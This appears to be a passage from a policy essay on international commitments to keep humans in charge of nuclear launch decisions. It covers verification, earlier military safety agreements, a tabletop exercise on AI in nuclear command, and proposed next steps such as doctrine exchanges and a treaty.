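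Either side could restore the old targets in seconds or minutes. The Arms Control Association's *Yeltsin Offers (Confusing) 'Detargeting' Pledge* (1997) describes the dispute that followed. Critics said nobody could verify the agreement and that it had no practical military significance. Supporters valued it as a symbol and argued that a missile launched by accident would no longer hit a strategic target. The Moscow Times' *Strategic Detargeting*, written soon after the deadline, argued that the change made an accidental nuclear war less likely, even though outside observers had not been allowed to confirm it.

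The American half of the agreement offered more protection than the Russian half, because Russian missiles launched by mistake would reportedly have gone back to their old targets. A Minuteman launched by mistake would have fallen in the sea, whatever Russia had done with its own missiles. So an unverified promise can do some good if it leads a government to change the settings on its own weapons. No nuclear-armed state is publicly known to have changed any equipment because of the commitment to human control.

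### What a rival's cheating would cost

In the CNAS paper, Scharre and Horowitz argue that verification matters less for this promise than for most arms control. A state that limits its missiles may be in danger if its rival secretly builds more. But a state that keeps humans in charge because it fears accidents has the same reason to do so whether or not its rival cheats. They therefore call the harm from a rival's cheating "relatively minimal" and suggest that verification is desirable but may not be a precondition for an agreement.

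That argument looks weaker if the rival has a hidden automatic system that misfires. Suppose such a system misfires once in 2,000 years on average, the standard used earlier. The chance of a misfire within 30 years is then about 1.5%, and if one happened, the honest state would suffer just as much as if it had never promised anything. If the honest state had also built an equally reliable system, the chance of at least one misfire in that time would be about 3%.

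Keeping the promise is therefore still the better policy, and copying the cheat would make both countries less safe. But a misfire could kill millions of people in the honest state, so "relatively minimal" describes only what that state loses by keeping its own promise. The honest state still has good reason to want to know what its rival has built.

Secrecy makes the danger worse. A government that knew about the system could avoid setting it off, for example by not attacking the general staff's communications in a conventional war. If it instead believed the rival's promise, it might attack them, expecting that a person would have to choose to retaliate. Governments should welcome such promises but not make war plans that depend on them.

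A state that fears decapitation also gives up more by making the promise. Scharre and Horowitz accept that such a state might refuse to sign, or sign and cheat. It could cheat in secret, because a system like Perimeter can reassure the leaders who own it even if nobody else knows it exists. But a leader who wanted to frighten an enemy with automation, like Putin in Schwartz and Horowitz's survey experiments, would have to announce it. The government most likely to cheat in secret is therefore one that fears decapitation, and such a government is also the least likely to admit inspectors.

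The argument is weaker for uncrewed platforms. A state that secretly put nuclear weapons on drones could gain longer patrols and keep weapons closer to its rival, which would then have less warning of an attack. If the rival had kept its own promise, it could reasonably feel it had made a bad bargain.

Punishing a cheat would be difficult in either case. No outside authority can enforce arms control agreements, so states generally rely on reciprocity, as *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) explains. Each side keeps its word partly because the other could respond in kind. But a country that fears accidents would gain nothing by automating its own missiles in return, so it would have to respond in some other way, such as publishing what it knew or suspending other cooperation.

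### Does a promise matter if nobody meant to break it?

If AI Frontiers is right that no government is ever likely to hand launch decisions to a machine, the promise may seem pointless, because governments would be promising not to do something they already want to avoid.

China's delay in agreeing is some evidence that the words matter. According to ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, American officials worked for a couple of years to get a statement from Beijing, and the one they got was simpler and narrower than their own. A government that thought the statement meaningless could have agreed to it much sooner, although Beijing may have been holding out for something in return.

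The other answer is that the promise is meant for people who have not yet faced the choice, including leaders of newer nuclear states, officials in military bureaucracies and future presidents. The evidence that it influences them is uneven.

Scharre and Horowitz suggest that an agreement could start a conversation with newer nuclear powers about how they make launch decisions. India and Pakistan have since publicly endorsed human control. Neither is known to have changed a weapon or procedure as a result, and both may have agreed with the principle all along. North Korea adopted its law on "automatic" retaliation in the same year the three Western powers published their joint paper. So the wording has spread, but there is no sign yet that it has dissuaded a government that wanted automation.

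They also argue that officials can use a public commitment to win arguments inside their own government. They don't test this claim, but something similar happened with the Incidents at Sea Agreement. In April 1980 the United States accused Soviet ships and aircraft of breaking the agreement's rules eight times around an American landing ship, the *Harlan County*. The head of the US Navy considered postponing the annual review meeting in Moscow. Winkler (2022) recounts in *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* that a Pentagon legal adviser, M. J. Cifrino, objected that the Soviets could call a delay a breach, and that the meeting was the place to seek redress. He won, and the delegation went. No comparable case is publicly known for human control of nuclear weapons, though such a dispute would probably be secret.

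The best evidence that the promises matter concerns their influence on future leaders. The Trump administration dropped many of its predecessor's policies, but in May 2026 it repeated the promise to keep a human in the loop, with the slightly looser wording discussed earlier. This evidence covers only one change of president in one country, and no president has yet had a strong reason to break the promise.

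A promise could also do harm if a state visibly breaks it. The CNAS paper warns that this can damage the norm as well as the state's own credibility, especially if other states don't object.

### How earlier measures fared

The Incidents at Sea Agreement has the best record. In May 1968 Soviet warships collided with an American destroyer. Two weeks later, on 25 May, a Soviet bomber crashed into the Norwegian Sea while making close passes over an American aircraft carrier, and the bomber's whole crew died. The agreement, signed in 1972, banned simulated attacks and required ships to keep clear of vessels that were launching aircraft. Pedrozo (2012), in *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement*, writes that incidents fell from 100 a year to 40 within two years. During the Yom Kippur War in 1973, nearly 150 American and Soviet warships gathered in the eastern Mediterranean without a serious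 incident.

US Navy Secretary John Lehman said in 1983 that the agreement had "worked very well". When a new kind of Soviet harassment became a pattern, the Americans raised it at the next annual meeting "and those practices stopped", he said. After Soviet officers complained, the Americans also changed how their fighters approached Soviet bombers.

Incidents continued after the agreement. Soviet ships deliberately bumped American ones in the Black Sea in 1988. Winkler's book lists more than 300 reportable incidents with Soviet, Russian and Chinese forces since 1972, according to the Naval Historical Foundation's review, *Incidents at Sea*. Better relations between Washington and Moscow may also explain some of the early fall in incidents. Still, the meetings went on through the hostile early 1980s, and both navies changed their behaviour in response to specific complaints.

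The agreements between the United States and China did less. The first, in 1998, committed the two militaries only to more talks on air and maritime safety, as The Diplomat's *US and China Conclude Annual Military Safety Talks in Hawaii* (2017) notes. In April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane near Hainan Island. The Chinese pilot died, and China held the American crew for 11 days. In 2009 Chinese vessels surrounded the *Impeccable*, an American surveillance ship, and tried to snag the sonar cable it was towing.

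The talks eventually produced rules of behaviour, set out in the Department of Defense's *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Rules of Behavior* (2014). Neither agreement has an enforcement process, according to *When Eagle Meets Dragon* on Andrew Erickson's website, and the CNAS paper reports that incidents continued after both.

Pedrozo, a retired navy captain who advised the Pentagon during the 1998 negotiations, thinks a copy of the Soviet agreement would not have worked either. The United States and the Soviet Union both wanted their ships to sail freely anywhere on the high seas, while China disputes America's right to gather intelligence near its coast. From 2005 to 2009, most of the harassment also came from Chinese maritime agencies and civilian boats, which an agreement between navies would not have covered. Pedrozo was arguing for a position, but the United States and China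 do disagree about the law.

India and China have agreements on how their troops should behave along their disputed Himalayan border. These did not prevent the clashes of 2020, in which 20 Indian and at least four Chinese soldiers died. But the soldiers fought mostly with clubs and stones. The CNAS paper finds that both sides generally avoided firearms, in line with agreements from 1996 and 2005, and that this probably reduced the death toll. That is encouraging because the soldiers generally followed this rule even after the wider effort to keep the peace had failed.

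These measures worked best when both sides wanted to avoid the same accident and could see each other's behaviour. A captain knows immediately if another ship has cut across his bow. Nuclear-armed states have an even stronger shared interest in avoiding an accidental launch, but they couldn't detect a hidden automatic trigger until it launched a weapon. Even with rules in place, the US and Chinese militaries disagreed about what each was entitled to do, and states likewise disagree about what "human control" means.

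### An exercise with officials and AI researchers

The Institute for Security and Technology, a Californian research group, ran a study for the US State Department on how to reduce the risks of AI in nuclear command. It held discussions, two workshops and a tabletop exercise. Participants included senior people from the State Department, the Pentagon and the White House science office, along with AI researchers, particularly from AI safety. Wehsener and colleagues do not say how many took part.

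In the exercise, players advised the leader of one of four fictional countries involved in a crisis. The game added AI to nuclear command in stages. Players first decided whether to adopt it and how to respond when a rival did. Later rounds covered merging data from several sources, using that data to support decisions, an enemy attack on the decision tools, and finally the use of AI in targeting.

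Players trusted human advice more than advice from machines. They readily accepted an imaginary program for reducing civilian casualties but argued over one that estimated the risk of escalation. Some wanted to leave AI systems running during the crisis to see how accurate they were, without acting on the results. Many worried that rivals would skip safety tests. They also saw a problem with helping rivals test properly, which would make the rivals' systems less likely to fail but might also make them more effective.

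The players' distrust of machines seems to conflict with the experiments on automation bias, but the setting may explain it. The AI researchers in the room kept asking sceptical questions, and Wehsener and colleagues think the results would probably have been very different without them. The players also knew that the exercise was about the risks of AI.

The participants proposed many confidence-building measures, which the study sorts into four groups: limits on military AI, standards for safe use, better crisis communication, and education and openness. It also places each measure on a scale by how much effort and international cooperation it requires. For limits on AI in nuclear forces, the measures range from a public remark, such as General Shanahan's rejection of an American dead hand, to an agreement signed by several nuclear-armed states. Such an agreement could require human involvement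 in launch decisions and limit uncrewed nuclear delivery systems.

The scale rates how hard a step would be but doesn't rate its effectiveness. The exercise did not test any of the measures or include the Russian and Chinese governments, whose cooperation most of the measures would need. In a newer project, described in the European Leadership Network's *Firebreaks*, three research groups plan to list specific policies and then assess them in tabletop exercises, which should be more informative.

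### What states could do next

The Arms Control Association reported in July 2026 that the states with the largest arsenals were not actively discussing how to implement or enforce the promise. That September, the United States and China agreed on a channel for AI incidents, which may help but isn't specifically about nuclear weapons.

That July, a gathering of Nobel laureates and others in Rome called for a treaty against the "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear command and launch systems. The European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* (2026) treats a treaty as a serious option but says negotiations would take time. It recommends starting with voluntary exchanges on human control and procedures for reporting incidents, which could help prepare for a treaty.

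| Step | What it could achieve | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange doctrine | Show which actions each state reserves for humans | States can leave out whatever they want to hide |
| Notify incidents | Stop a malfunction from looking like an attack | The other side may not believe the message |
| Share the results of fail-safe reviews | Spread good safety practice and show that a state takes the problem seriously | Detailed results would tell a rival where to attack |
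| Sign a treaty among the five NPT nuclear-weapon states | Make the promise harder to abandon | Slow, nearly impossible to verify, and leaves out four nuclear-armed states |

Exchanging doctrine looks like the best place to start, because it takes little effort and addresses the confusion over definitions. Each government could state whether software alone may alert a leader to an attack, whether an officer must be free to refuse an order, and whether a nuclear-armed vehicle may leave its base without a crew. The answers could be false, but a later government that wanted to automate would have to contradict a specific statement. The five NPT powers already meet to discuss risk reduction, and the European Leadership Network wants them to adopt a common agenda on human control. India and Pakistan would need another forum.

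Reporting incidents to the other side could do more good in an actual crisis. A government whose drone had lost its link, or whose warning system had produced a strange alert, could call its rival before the rival drew the wrong conclusion. It would have to admit an embarrassing fault, and the rival might suspect a trick. Regularly reporting small incidents would help, since officers who had received 20 honest reports would have more reason to believe the next one. The American and Soviet navies did something similar with their annual meetings.

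States would have to be more careful about sharing the results of fail-safe reviews. A full report would list the weaknesses in a country's nuclear forces, information that Coe and Vaynman expect governments to protect. A state could instead publish who carried out the review, which kinds of system they examined and whether the government accepted their recommendations. It could also share a general lesson, such as that a test had revealed an unexpected fault, once it had fixed the fault. Outsiders could check little of this, but a review would make the state's own forces safer even if rivals did not believe what it published.

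A treaty would be the strongest commitment and the hardest to get. Russia objects to undefined terms, and US ratification would need the votes of two-thirds of the Senate. Negotiators could finish sooner if they left out inspections and only made the existing promises legally binding. Such a treaty would not detect cheating, but it would give officials and courts in some countries more to cite than a sentence in a policy review. It would work better if the governments exchanged definitions first, because otherwise five states could sign the same words and still disagree about whether they allowed Russia's Perimeter system.
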